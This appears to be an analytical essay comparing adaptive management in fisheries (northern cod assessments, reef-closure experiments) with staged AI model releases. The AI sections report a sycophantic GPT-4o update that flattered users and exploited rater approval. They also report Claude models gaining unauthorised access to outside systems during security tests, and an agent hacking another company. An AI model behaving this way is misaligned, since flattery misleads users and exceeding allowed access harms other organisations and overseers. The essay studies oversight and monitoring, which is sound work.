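### The recovery and the moving limit

The cod stock began to grow again around 2010. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after the official status of the stock improved from "critical" to "cautious". Much of that improvement came from a change in the limit reference point, the stock size below which managers consider serious harm likely.

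*Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025) explains the old limit and the new one. From 2010 the limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock had produced a fair number of young. After a 2023 review, the department based the limit on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. It estimates the size the spawning stock would be at that level of fishing and sets the limit at 40% of that size. In September 2025 it added an upper threshold at 80% of that size, above which the stock counts as "healthy".

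Regular, who leads the department's cod assessment, had recommended keeping a limit based on the production of young fish. The new type of limit depends heavily on assumptions about how fast cod grow, mature and die, and all three rates have changed since the 1950s. The new limit varied by about 260,000 tonnes across three versions of the model with different natural death rates. A limit set at the spawning stock that produces half the maximum number of young varied by only 48,000 tonnes.

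This choice can determine whether a stock is classed as critical or healthy. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that the new threshold for a healthy stock is 270,000 tonnes lower than the old limit for a critical one. Combined with the department's 2025 figures, that difference implies an old limit of nearly 800,000 tonnes. The spawning stock, estimated at 542,000 tonnes in 2026, would have been critical under the old rule but has a 70% chance of being healthy under the new one.

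There is a reasonable case for lowering the limit. Rice argues that the ocean has changed so much that the stock could not reach the old target under any management. If so, the old limit would have kept the fishery closed awaiting a recovery that could not happen. Schijns and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, a "shifting baseline", in which people judge a stock against a recent period when fishing had already reduced it.

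The new limit can also fall when the stock does badly. If cod grow more slowly or die younger, the estimated stock at maximum sustainable yield tends to be smaller, and so does the limit, which is 40% of that estimate. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that such changes have lowered both thresholds, and that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in the amount of fish justifies.

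### Two estimates of the same fish

Estimates of the stock have also changed a great deal. The table compares the spawning stock estimates in the 2026 assessment with those in the previous one, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). Figures are in thousands of tonnes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Year | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
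|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541 (433–677) | 284 (198–410) |
| 2023 | 496 (380–648) | 291 (217–389) |
| 2024 | 444 (356–553) | 338 (268–426) |
| 2025 | 524 (404–678) | 449 (363–554) |
| 2026 | – | 542 (423–696) |

The two intervals for 2022 do not overlap. The stock shrank slightly between 2022 and 2025 according to the earlier assessment, but grew by 58% according to the later one. The department first set the "healthy" threshold in 2025, and the stock appeared to pass it that year. The later estimates put the stock just below the threshold in 2025.

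An important difference between the assessments is the tagging data. Scientists tag cod and release them, and people who catch a tagged fish are supposed to send in the tag. The share of tags returned indicates what share of the stock was caught. For example, if boats land 20,000 tonnes and 4% of the tags come back, the stock is about 500,000 tonnes. But if people send in only half of the tags they find, the boats caught 8% of the fish, and the stock is only about 250,000 tonnes.

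Catches have risen in recent years, so more tags should have come back, but the number did not increase. This suggested that boats were taking a smaller share of the stock than the surveys and catch records implied. The department does not know why the estimates differ. People may be sending in fewer of the tags they find, or there may be too few tagged fish in the north, where cod seem to be increasing. The surveys could also be wrong, for example if more cod now spend the winter close to shore, where the research ships don't go.

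As an interim measure, the department left out all tagging data since 2020. This made the estimates more stable from one assessment to the next. It also made them more cautious, because the tagging data had indicated a larger stock. But removing one of two conflicting measurements will usually make a model more stable, whichever one was wrong.

### The 2026 quota

On 12 June 2026 the Canadian government raised the commercial quota for northern cod from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes because the stock was in the healthy zone for the first time since the moratorium. The government said that a total harvest rate of 12% would balance conservation with economic opportunity. It also wanted to support a year-round fishery, with 70% of the quota going to inshore boats (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

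Two conservation groups had urged caution. One of them, Oceana Canada, argued in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (April 2026) that the "healthy" label came mostly from changed benchmarks, not from a meaningful increase in cod, and that capelin were at about 20% of their level before the collapse. The criticism of the benchmarks is well founded, but the department does estimate that the spawning stock grew by about a fifth during 2025.

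Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to hold the total catch at 42,867 tonnes until the stock had grown for longer. A harvest rate of 12% is about 65,000 tonnes, close to one of the scenarios the department tested in its projections.

| Total catch per year | Chance that the stock is smaller in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance that it is critical in 2029 | Chance that it is healthy in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
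| None | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 tonnes | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 tonnes | 44% | 5% | 60% |

On these figures, the larger catch adds a modest risk. But the projections assume that capelin stay at their average level for 2024 to 2026, a period that included some of the best years since the collapse. A year earlier, when it expected fewer capelin, the department put the chance of a critical stock by 2028 at 20%, even with a catch of only about 21,000 tonnes.

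The total catch is also uncertain because nobody measures the recreational catch directly. The department used to estimate it from tag returns but has stopped doing so for the years since 2020 because of the unexplained change in the tags. In May 2026 the government nevertheless allowed recreational fishing seven days a week.

Some people think the department has been too cautious. The harvesters' union, FFAW-Unifor, complained in *2J3KL Cod Assessment Highlights DFO’s Failure to Predict Stock Status* (April 2025) that official projections of decline "don't match what harvesters are seeing". The next assessment showed growth, which supported the union. Good fishing is weak evidence on its own, though, because crews in the Bonavista corridor also saw plenty of cod in 1990.

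### Measuring a stock by fishing it

Catch rates and tag returns come from fishers, so they depend on where fishers go and what they report. Suppose a fleet fishes ten equally rich grounds one at a time, leaving each when it is empty. After nine grounds are empty, the average catch rate can be as high as at the start, because the boats now fish only the tenth. A survey that kept sampling all ten would show a 90% decline. A company that monitors an AI system through its active users can miss harm in the same way, because people who left after a bad experience no longer appear in its logs.

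A survey independent of the fleet can still mislead if it covers too little of the area. Rose and colleagues report that every measure in the south, including the echo-sounder and research-trawl surveys, increased while the stock as a whole declined.

Surveying the whole area also has a drawback, because fish that crowd together are hard to sample. If 1.5% of random trawls hit a dense group, as in the data Hutchings used, a survey of 100 trawls has a 22% chance of hitting none and a 19% chance of hitting three or more. The estimate could change severalfold from one year to the next with no change in the stock. Larger surveys reduce this problem but cost more, and the 2025 survey of northern cod was incomplete even as planned.

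Because every measure can fail, disagreement between measures is useful evidence. In the mid-1980s the offshore and inshore fisheries showed opposite trends, and in the 2020s tagging data conflicted with the surveys. Both conflicts were good reasons to doubt the estimates more than their confidence intervals suggested, though neither revealed the stock's true size.

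## Why do managers so rarely run the experiments they need?

Managers rarely run deliberate experiments because the costs and the blame come early, while the knowledge comes years later and mostly helps other people. Many agencies say they practise adaptive management, but few have tested one policy against another. Some of their objections are excuses for delay, but others are sound, because an experiment can harm a rare species or cost people their income, and some problems don't suit experiments.

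### How often managers experiment

In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two of these had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners couldn't find a practical experiment. The remaining 16 either ended without a visible product or got stuck refining their models. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never led to an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring.

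These counts come from one advocate, Walters, who helped invent adaptive management. He uses the term to mean experiments, so he counts as failures some programmes that other people would call adaptive. He also has a reason to blame institutions rather than the idea for the poor record.

Independent reviews also find few applications of adaptive management. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the ecological literature and found 1,336 articles on it. Only 61 claimed to put it into practice, and these described 54 projects. Twenty-seven of the projects had quantitative results, and 13 compared their results with a model of how the ecosystem works. Rist, Campbell and Frost (2012), in *Adaptive management*, read 187 papers from 2009. More than half recommended adaptive management, but only 15 reported using it. Nine of the 15 reported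 success, and none compared the outcome with what another approach would have achieved.

Experiments are clearly rare, but nobody knows exactly how rare. Neither review gives a success rate, because an article that only recommends adaptive management can't be counted as a failed attempt at it. The searches also miss experiments that agencies describe only in their own reports or under another name. Westgate and colleagues found no fisheries project that claimed to use adaptive management, although Australia had run at least two large fishing experiments by then.

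### Models in place of tests

Walters gave four reasons in 1997. Agencies build models instead of running tests, experiments look too costly or risky, officials and scientists protect their own interests, and conservationists disagree about what to conserve.

In seven of Walters's 25 cases, agencies followed the first planning models by spending years collecting data and building more complex models. At one workshop, an agency representative called the planners' work "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters thought extra detail could make predictions worse. For example, to predict how many young fish each adult produces, a modeller multiplies the number of eggs by the survival rates of eggs, fry and juveniles. If each of these four numbers is 20% too high, the prediction is 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times the true figure.

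A detailed model can also fit the past and still be wrong about the cause. Power stations on the Hudson River in New York kill fish larvae when they draw in cooling water. Hilborn and colleagues built models in which this hardly affects striped bass, because larvae survive better when there are fewer of them. Their evidence was that far more larvae appeared after fishery closures in the mid-1980s, while the number of older young fish apparently didn't rise. The fisheries scientist R. B. Deriso replied that survival had fallen through the 1980s, and that better sewage treatment could explain the fall equally well, by making the river less fertile.

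If crowding and cleaner water both increased over the same years, more modelling can't separate their effects, but an experiment might. If the nuclear plants shut down together to refuel every second year, the number of larvae they killed would alternate between low and high. Sewage treatment doesn't alternate, so if the number of young bass rose and fell with the shutdowns, the plants would be the likely cause.

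Models are more useful when the suspected causes began at different times. White sturgeon in the Kootenai River, which runs through Montana and British Columbia, stopped producing enough young after the Libby Dam was built. Walters and a colleague, Josh Korman, calculated that the loss of backwaters would have caused the failure many years sooner, and the loss of nutrients several years later. Reduced summer flows fit the timing. This result could save managers from paying to fertilise the river or rebuild backwaters to help the sturgeon.

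### What a test costs, and what refusing it may cost

The Hudson experiment would have cost several million dollars a year in lost fuel and replacement electricity. Walters replies that refusing a test has a cost too. Environmental groups wanted the New York Power Authority to build cooling towers, which could cost as much as $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance that a court or legislature will force the Authority to build them, the expected cost of refusing the test is 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million. A ten-year test at $5 million a year would cost $50 million, half as much.

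This comparison works only if the test removes the risk of the forced change. Walters has in mind an experiment that shows radical change to be unnecessary, but an honest experiment might show the opposite. The operator gains from the test only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *F* > *C*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a forced change without and with the test, *F* is the cost of that change, and *C* is the cost of the test. In this example, the test has to lower the chance by more than five percentage points.

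Suppose a reassuring result would lower the chance to 2%, while evidence of serious harm would raise it to 60%. If the operator thinks the bad result has a 10% chance of occurring, *p*₁ is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%, or 7.8%. The expected cost of running the test is then $78 million for the towers plus $50 million for the test itself, or $128 million, compared with $100 million for refusing. But for the public, the possibility of discovering serious harm is a main reason to run the test. An operator can therefore lower its own expected costs by refusing an experiment that would benefit everyone else.

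Walters recognises part of this difficulty. He asks, without answering, how to persuade businesses to cooperate when an experiment may reveal worse effects than they expect. He also accepts that businesses have no objective way to estimate the chance of a forced change. If that chance were 2% instead of 10%, the expected cost of refusing would be only $20 million, so even a test certain to reassure everyone would not be worth $50 million to the operator.

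### Who pays, who benefits and who agreed

In most management experiments, the people who pay are not the people who benefit, whereas the operator in the cost argument does both. Animal populations often take a decade or two to respond fully, so today's fishers and electricity customers bear the costs and a later generation gets most of the benefit. Standard economic methods also give less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $100 million in 20 years is worth $55 million today, and at 7% it is worth $26 million.

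Walters argues that people already accept a duty to later generations when they pay for parks or obey laws on sustainable use, and that they should also accept a duty to provide them with better information. This is a good reason to spend public money on experiments, but a weaker reason to make a few fishing communities pay for them without compensation.

Experiments are harder to justify when they put rare species at risk. The snail kite, a bird of prey, is abundant in one part of the Florida Everglades because managers regulate the water there. An experiment that restored natural water levels could harm it. Walters notes that the existing policy may not protect such species either, so managers should compare the two risks. That is fair when both risks are uncertain, but a population that dies out during an experiment can't return when the experiment ends. Walters also advises managers to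 look for reversible treatments. The Hudson shutdowns are reversible, unlike the cooling towers, which are effectively permanent.

People affected by an experiment may not have agreed to it. Unlike a patient invited to join a drug trial, a fisher can't opt out when a fishing ground is closed. In *Appraising adaptive management*, Lee (1999), a social scientist who had tried to use the method as a decision-maker, points out that these experiments change how people earn their living, and that the inhabitants of protected areas in developing countries often have little voice in official decisions.

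Lee proposes that the opposing sides agree on the questions before anyone designs an experiment, even if their long-term goals differ. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome answer later, though agreeing on a question doesn't mean consenting to the treatment. Lee thinks agencies have usually done this in the wrong order, with experts drawing up a plan first and local people then seeing the science as the other side's weapon.

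### Officials, scientists and rival conservation goals

Sometimes an agency pays for a large change in policy but learns little from it. On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water in spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, away from predators. This cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Walters objected that nobody could separate its effect from changes in hatcheries, habitat and survival at sea. He suggested deliberately varying the flow, for example by releasing the extra water only every second year. That would roughly halve the cost and produce a comparison. (It would not be free of risk, though. If the water does help, salmon that migrate in the other years lose its protection.)

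Walters blames the missed opportunity partly on officials who think that admitting uncertainty would weaken their agency. He also blames scientists who persuade funders that their own specialism is essential. An oceanographer asks for better models of currents and a plankton specialist for better data on plankton, but managers can use the results only if other people study all the remaining links between the policy and the fish. A field experiment directly measures the policy's overall effect on the fish, so it can make some of that research unnecessary.

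Conservationists can also disagree with one another. The cold, regulated water below the Libby Dam supports a rainbow trout fishery, but the endangered sturgeon probably need the spring floods that the dam prevents. Walters warns that a compromise, such as a moderate flood, might disrupt the trout and still be too small to help the sturgeon. Managers would then learn little about what a full flood could do, and both groups would be worse off.

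### Opening protected reefs to fishing

The Great Barrier Reef experiment caused a dispute of this kind. It tested how line fishing affects coral trout and other reef fish, and whether closing reefs to fishing protects them. According to Walters, environmental groups bitterly opposed it, arguing that the authorities should close more reefs and use computer models to study the effects of fishing. *Australia Takes Barriers Off World's Greatest Reef* (The Christian Science Monitor, January 1997) quoted a representative of the Wildlife Preservation Society as saying that opening a historically closed reef "should be an act of last resort".

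Conservationists disagreed about the experiment. *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef* (Mapstone, Davies and colleagues, 2004) reports that the Queensland Conservation Council and the Australian Marine Conservation Society supported it, as did the main bodies for commercial and recreational fishing. Some individual fishers opposed it because it would also close reefs where they fished. The researchers held public meetings and distributed more than 4,000 pamphlets. The Australian Parliament then had to amend the marine park's zoning plans before the experiment could start.

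The researchers needed an experiment because nobody had suitable data from before the original closures. In most regions, fish were more abundant on reefs closed to fishing, but those reefs might already have had more fish before they closed. The experiment used 24 reefs in four groups of six. In each group, four reefs had been closed for 10 to 12 years and two had always been open. Two of the closed reefs stayed closed for comparison. The other two each opened for a year, one in 1997 and one in 1999, so that an unusual year would not distort all the results. The two open reefs each had a year of heavier fishing and then closed for five years.

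Across the four groups, the plan exposed eight protected reefs to fishing for a year each and gave eight fished reefs five years of protection. This looks milder than the plan's opponents suggested, although fishers can remove a lot of fish in a year. At one reef near Storm Cay, in the south, observers recorded a catch of about 2.6 tonnes of coral trout in the first two weeks after the reef opened to fishing in 1997.

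Near Lizard Island, in the north, the researchers recorded 12 kilograms. They could open a reef to fishing, but they couldn't make fishers go there. An earlier plan included subsidised fishing, which they dropped because of practical and political constraints. The experiment therefore tested heavy fishing in some places and very little in others, even though the reefs officially received the same treatment.

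By 2000, fishing on formerly closed reefs had reduced the target fish to about the level on nearby open reefs. Mapstone and colleagues consider this the most convincing evidence that the closures had worked. The effects on the fish that coral trout eat were much less clear, and it was too early to tell how quickly the newly fished reefs would recover fully.

So the experiment temporarily opened reefs that its opponents wanted to keep closed, and its results supported their belief that closures protect fish. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) later reported that the biomass of coral trout in no-fishing zones had more than doubled in surveys from 1983 to 2012. It concluded that stocks had begun to improve under the original zoning and improved much more after protection was expanded in 2004.

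Mapstone and colleagues also used computer models to simulate nearly 4,000 reef populations of coral trout under different policies. Total spawning stock depended mainly on how much of the reef was closed, while fishers' catch rates depended more on the total amount of fishing. The simulation compared more policies than an experiment on 24 reefs could have, but it couldn't show whether the existing closures had protected real fish.

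### Money, candour and leadership

By 2007 Walters had traced most failures to three institutional problems: too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of organising an experiment.

California's marine reserves illustrate the lack of monitoring. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters describes how the law required an adaptive approach and many local groups helped choose the reserves' size and location, but there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which reserves did any good. Choosing a reserve gives people something immediate to argue over, while counting fish takes years of funding and may show that they chose badly.

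Fisheries assessments show why experts may hide uncertainty. Walters reported that assessment teams routinely expressed more confidence than their data justified, because they expected the industry to seize on the highest estimate. Suppose a stock could be anywhere between 200,000 and 600,000 tonnes, and the rule is to catch 20% of it. A team that publishes this range can expect demands for a quota of 120,000 tonnes, which would be 60% of the stock if the low estimate is right. Publishing only a single estimate of 400,000 tonnes avoids that argument, but it hides the uncertainty that an experiment could reduce.

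The reef project shows how long an experiment can be delayed for lack of someone to lead it. Researchers proposed the experiment in 1988, and Walters and the fisheries scientist Keith Sainsbury studied its feasibility in 1990. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, took up the research on trawling, but no institution took on the research on line fishing until a new reef research centre began work in 1993. The first protected reefs opened to fishing in 1997, nine years after the proposal. Some of the delay produced a better design and wider support, but a smaller project without a dedicated centre might not have survived the wait.

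### Programmes that kept learning

Sainsbury had more success with a fishery for bottom-dwelling fish off north-west Australia. Before the experiment, he compared four explanations for the fishery's decline and calculated that testing them could quadruple the expected value of the catch. The results strongly supported one explanation, and managers changed the rules. Lee called this the high-water mark of adaptive management, though it took about a decade. It also had the advantage that the value of the catch was a reasonable measure of success for most purposes. In disputes such as the one over the Everglades, no common measure exists for kites, wading birds and farm drainage.

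The longest-running success in the United States is the management of waterfowl hunting. Each year since 1995, managers have used Bayesian updating to revise the weight they give to competing population models, then used the revised weights to guide the next hunting regulations. The programme also meets all six criteria that Westgate and colleagues used to assess projects, including regular monitoring and changes to management based on the results.

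This is partly because managers have to set the rules every year, so they can test the models' predictions with each decision and use the result soon afterwards. It also helped that they began with a single measurable objective, the largest sustainable harvest. Updating the models doesn't require probing, so no one has to give up a hunting season for an experiment. This probably made the programme easier to accept, but if the rules hardly change from year to year, updating without probing has the same weakness as the steady catch in the two-model fishery.

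The programme has not achieved everything its managers wanted. *Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026) describes how managers came to see the size of the harvest as a poor measure of what people valued, which was hunters' participation and satisfaction. Better population models could not have corrected that mistake, because they only predict how to reach the chosen objective. A 2012 plan also called for combined management of hunting and habitat, but different authorities still run the two and coordinate through informal networks without shared decision rules. Johnson, who has co-written several studies of the programme, considers this work unfinished even in one of the most sophisticated programmes in the world.

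### Why officials may be right to avoid experiments

Johnson and Pine argue that officials who avoid experiments are often responding rationally to the incentives of their jobs. Suppose an official who expects to stay in the job for four years is considering a ten-year experiment. The protests and monitoring bills would begin almost at once, but a successor would announce the results. People could easily blame the official for approving the experiment if it went badly, but few would remember who had approved it if it went well.

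Delay, by contrast, often seems to work. A problem usually attracts attention when it is at its worst, and as Lee notes, a less extreme year tends to follow an extreme one whatever anyone does. An official who responds to a terrible salmon run by ordering another study will often see a better run the next year. The official avoids the burden of an experiment and may get credit for the recovery.

An experiment also makes officials' mistakes easier to see. To run one properly, they have to write down rival explanations and say in advance what result would change their policy, and opponents can then hold them to it. Johnson and Pine give the example of smallmouth bass, an invasive fish that may become established in the Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam. Agencies want a single forecast of how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it. Because so much about breeding, temperature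 and predation is uncertain, they would do better to keep several hypotheses and decide beforehand how new evidence will change their actions. But that approach is harder to defend in public than a confident forecast.

Promotion can strengthen this caution over time. If an agency rewards people more reliably for following procedure than for admitting error, cautious people end up running it. Johnson and Pine want agencies to reward managers who change course because of evidence, and to keep a record of what they predicted, did and learned. They also want each programme to have a trained decision analyst with no policy agenda, who keeps the work moving from planning to action.

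The article draws on experience and earlier literature, not new data, so it doesn't measure how much these incentives matter. Waterfowl managers also work in government agencies and have kept their programme going for three decades. The kind of problem an agency faces must therefore matter as well as its incentives.

### Does the problem suit adaptive management?

Johnson and Pine recommend seven questions, based on earlier guidance from the US Department of the Interior, for deciding whether adaptive management fits a problem. The table pairs each question with a case where the answer was "no" or at least doubtful.

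| Question | A difficult case |
|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker have the legal authority to act? | The reef park authority couldn't open the closed reefs until Parliament amended the zoning plans |
| Will the decision come up again? | An operator builds cooling towers only once |
| Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives? | Trout and sturgeon in the Kootenai River need different flows |
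| Can managers list a limited set of options? | Planners found no practical experiment in two of Walters's 25 cases |
| Can scientists build plausible models and quantify the main uncertainties? | New data on Pacific halibut contradicted every scenario that scientists had thought plausible |
| Can monitoring guide decisions, test predictions and measure progress? | California showed little commitment to monitoring its marine reserves |
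| Can managers change later decisions because of what they learn? | Litigation over endangered salmon diverted the Columbia River programme before its experiments got far |

If any answer is "no", Johnson and Pine advise using another method. If each answer were "yes" 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 21% of problems would pass all seven questions. Some attempts that Walters counted as failures may therefore have been poor candidates from the start, and agencies may have been right to drop them.

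But a "no" isn't always permanent. The reef experiment lacked legal authority in 1995, and it went ahead because Parliament changed the rules. Money can fix a lack of monitoring, and negotiation can sometimes produce an agreed objective. But on the Missouri River, where a formal committee brought the rival interests together, some members still worked outside it to block recovery measures they disliked.

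The question about models is harder to answer in advance, because the halibut scientists would reasonably have said "yes" before the new data came in.

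## Does releasing AI in stages count as learning by experiment?

Releasing AI in stages is partly an experiment. A developer can give a new model to randomly chosen users, compare them with everyone else, and often withdraw the model within a day or so. But developers seldom write down beforehand what might go wrong or which result would stop the release, and they tend to judge a model by how much people like it. Even a well-run staged release can reveal only recurring harms that somebody notices.

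### From a few users to everyone

Developers usually test a model in-house, release it to a limited group, and widen access if nothing alarming happens. Many also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. After the launch they monitor complaints, ratings and usage. If they don't like what they see, they can return everyone to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

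A small first stage limits how many people a bad model can hurt. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A full release would harm about 5,000 people in the first week, while a release to 1% of users would harm about 50.

The smaller stage helps only if the developer notices those 50 cases. Let *N* be the number of users in the stage, *h* the weekly rate of harm, and *d* the share of cases that the developer recognises. The developer can then expect to find

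*N* × *h* × *d*

cases a week. If it recognises one case in a hundred, that is half a case a week, and there is a 61% chance that the first week looks perfectly clean. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires an expected number of about 3, which takes six weeks at this stage.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the developer's argument for learning from release. OpenAI accepts that its tests can't predict every issue, and writes that for subtle or emerging problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". For example, people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much a year earlier. A test designed before then could easily have left this use out.

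### The flattering update

OpenAI published that argument a few days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had run four kinds of check on it before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
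| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

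The A/B test misled OpenAI because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the training signals, and the A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model can earn good ratings by being useful or by being agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human raters instead of giving better answers.

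A harmful change can look like an improvement, as in this invented example. Suppose 1,000 people describe a rash plan, and the old model encourages 10% of them while the new one encourages 40%. If people give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging answers and 50% of discouraging ones, approval rises from 54% to 66%, even though harmful encouragement has quadrupled. Testing on a million people would measure that 12-point rise more precisely, but approval ratings alone still wouldn't reveal the harm.

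The update also combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the model's data were. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so testing every combination is impractical. OpenAI did test the final combination, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Rolling back all the changes at once was the quickest way to protect users, but it could not show which change had caused the problem.

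Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers may spot things that employees miss, but they are a poor comparison group because people who sign up to test a chatbot probably differ from those who turn to it for advice in a crisis.

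### How the release compares with active adaptation

An active experiment would have started from competing explanations. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not ask its testers to look for it. If someone had written down the hypothesis that training on ratings may make the model agree with people more, a simple test could have checked it. The testers could have posed as people with opposite opinions, asked both versions the same question, and counted how often each version agreed with both opinions.

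This weakness extends well beyond one update. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A company that has not said what would prove it wrong can treat almost any result as reassuring.

OpenAI had a comparison group, which most fisheries experiments lacked, but the comparison was too short to detect some harms. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Emotional dependence, for example, might take months to develop. Keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for six months would have made such a change easier to detect, with few drawbacks. But it would not have captured effects that spread between users, such as scams written with the new version.

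The monitoring also has to be independent of the product's success. Ratings from satisfied users are not independent in this way, and neither is a company's search of its own records, even a thorough one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's family of models, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while it was assembling records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The prospect of an outside check had therefore helped before METR reported anything. A much larger search then found nothing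 else as severe.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR itself discloses the social ties. The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about social ties, since an evaluator without those ties would still depend on Anthropic's permission.

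The last requirement is a rule, set in advance, for what a bad result will change. OpenAI had such a rule for some dangers, since its safety evaluations could block a launch. It had no such rule for the model's personality, and it decided how much that evidence should count only after seeing it, when the product was ready to launch. Its new promise to block launches on "qualitative signals" is an improvement, but it doesn't specify how many testers must be uneasy to block one.

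In Walters and Holling's terms, the April launch was therefore closer to passive adaptation than to an active experiment. OpenAI acted on its best guess about what users wanted and corrected the guess after it failed. That quick correction is the main reason the episode did not do more damage.

### Do people object to being tested on?

Developers may hesitate to run open experiments because they expect a backlash. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found some evidence for this expectation in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often rated an A/B test as inappropriate even though others thought it fine to impose either A or B on everyone without testing.

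Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagreed in *Critical Condition*, a paper on experiments by companies. In their six studies, people accepted an experiment if they accepted all the policies in it, even when the experiment involved deception or took place without consent. If one policy was unacceptable, people disliked the experiment less than they disliked that policy on its own.

They also pointed out that comparing average ratings can mislead. Suppose half of a group rates policy A at 4 out of 5 and policy B at 2, and the other half does the reverse. Both policies average 3. An experiment exposes some people to each policy, so if everyone rates the experiment by the policy they like less, it averages 2. The experiment then looks less popular than either policy, although nobody objects to experimenting.

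Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this problem in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* by asking the same people about both the policies and the experiment. Some still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. So some people do seem to dislike experiments, at least in some scenarios, but we don't yet know how common this is among technology companies' customers. All these studies relied mainly on people's opinions of imagined cases, and someone who calls a trial inappropriate in a survey may keep using the product.

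On either view, an A/B test doesn't excuse giving people a version they would reject if they understood it. A full launch is hardly more respectful than a test. In April 2025, OpenAI tested its update on a small number of users and then gave it to everyone else without announcing it in advance.

### Where the fisheries comparison holds

Thumbs-up ratings, like catch rates, can stay high while the situation gets worse. Catch rates for northern cod stayed high because the fleet went where the fish were, and the GPT-4o update similarly got high ratings because it had learned to give answers that people would approve of.

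AI developers and fishing crews also face similar commercial pressure. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, just as a skipper who leaves fish in the sea may be leaving them for someone else. Restraint tends to come after damage. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow its model development, a month after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training after a series of incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, partly so that they can verify commitments to slow down. Fishing countries put observers on one another's boats for a similar reason.

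Both industries also make commitments that are hard to undo. A developer can roll back a chatbot in a day, but that doesn't undo a decision someone made on its advice. Businesses build products around a model and people come to rely on it, so withdrawing it becomes more disruptive the longer it is in use. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

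### Where it fails

Experiments on software are far cheaper and quicker than experiments on fisheries. The Great Barrier Reef experiment took nine years to get under way. OpenAI could assign thousands of users at random, and it finished reversing its full release about five days after that release began. By Johnson and Pine's seven questions, a chatbot update is an unusually good candidate for adaptive management, if only because the decision recurs several times a year. Developers therefore have less excuse than fisheries managers for skipping the experiment.

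But users, unlike fish, can respond to the design of a study, as when participants in the search experiment installed other extensions to escape AI Mode. Rivals can also copy a new feature during a limited release, so the market may have changed before the next stage begins.

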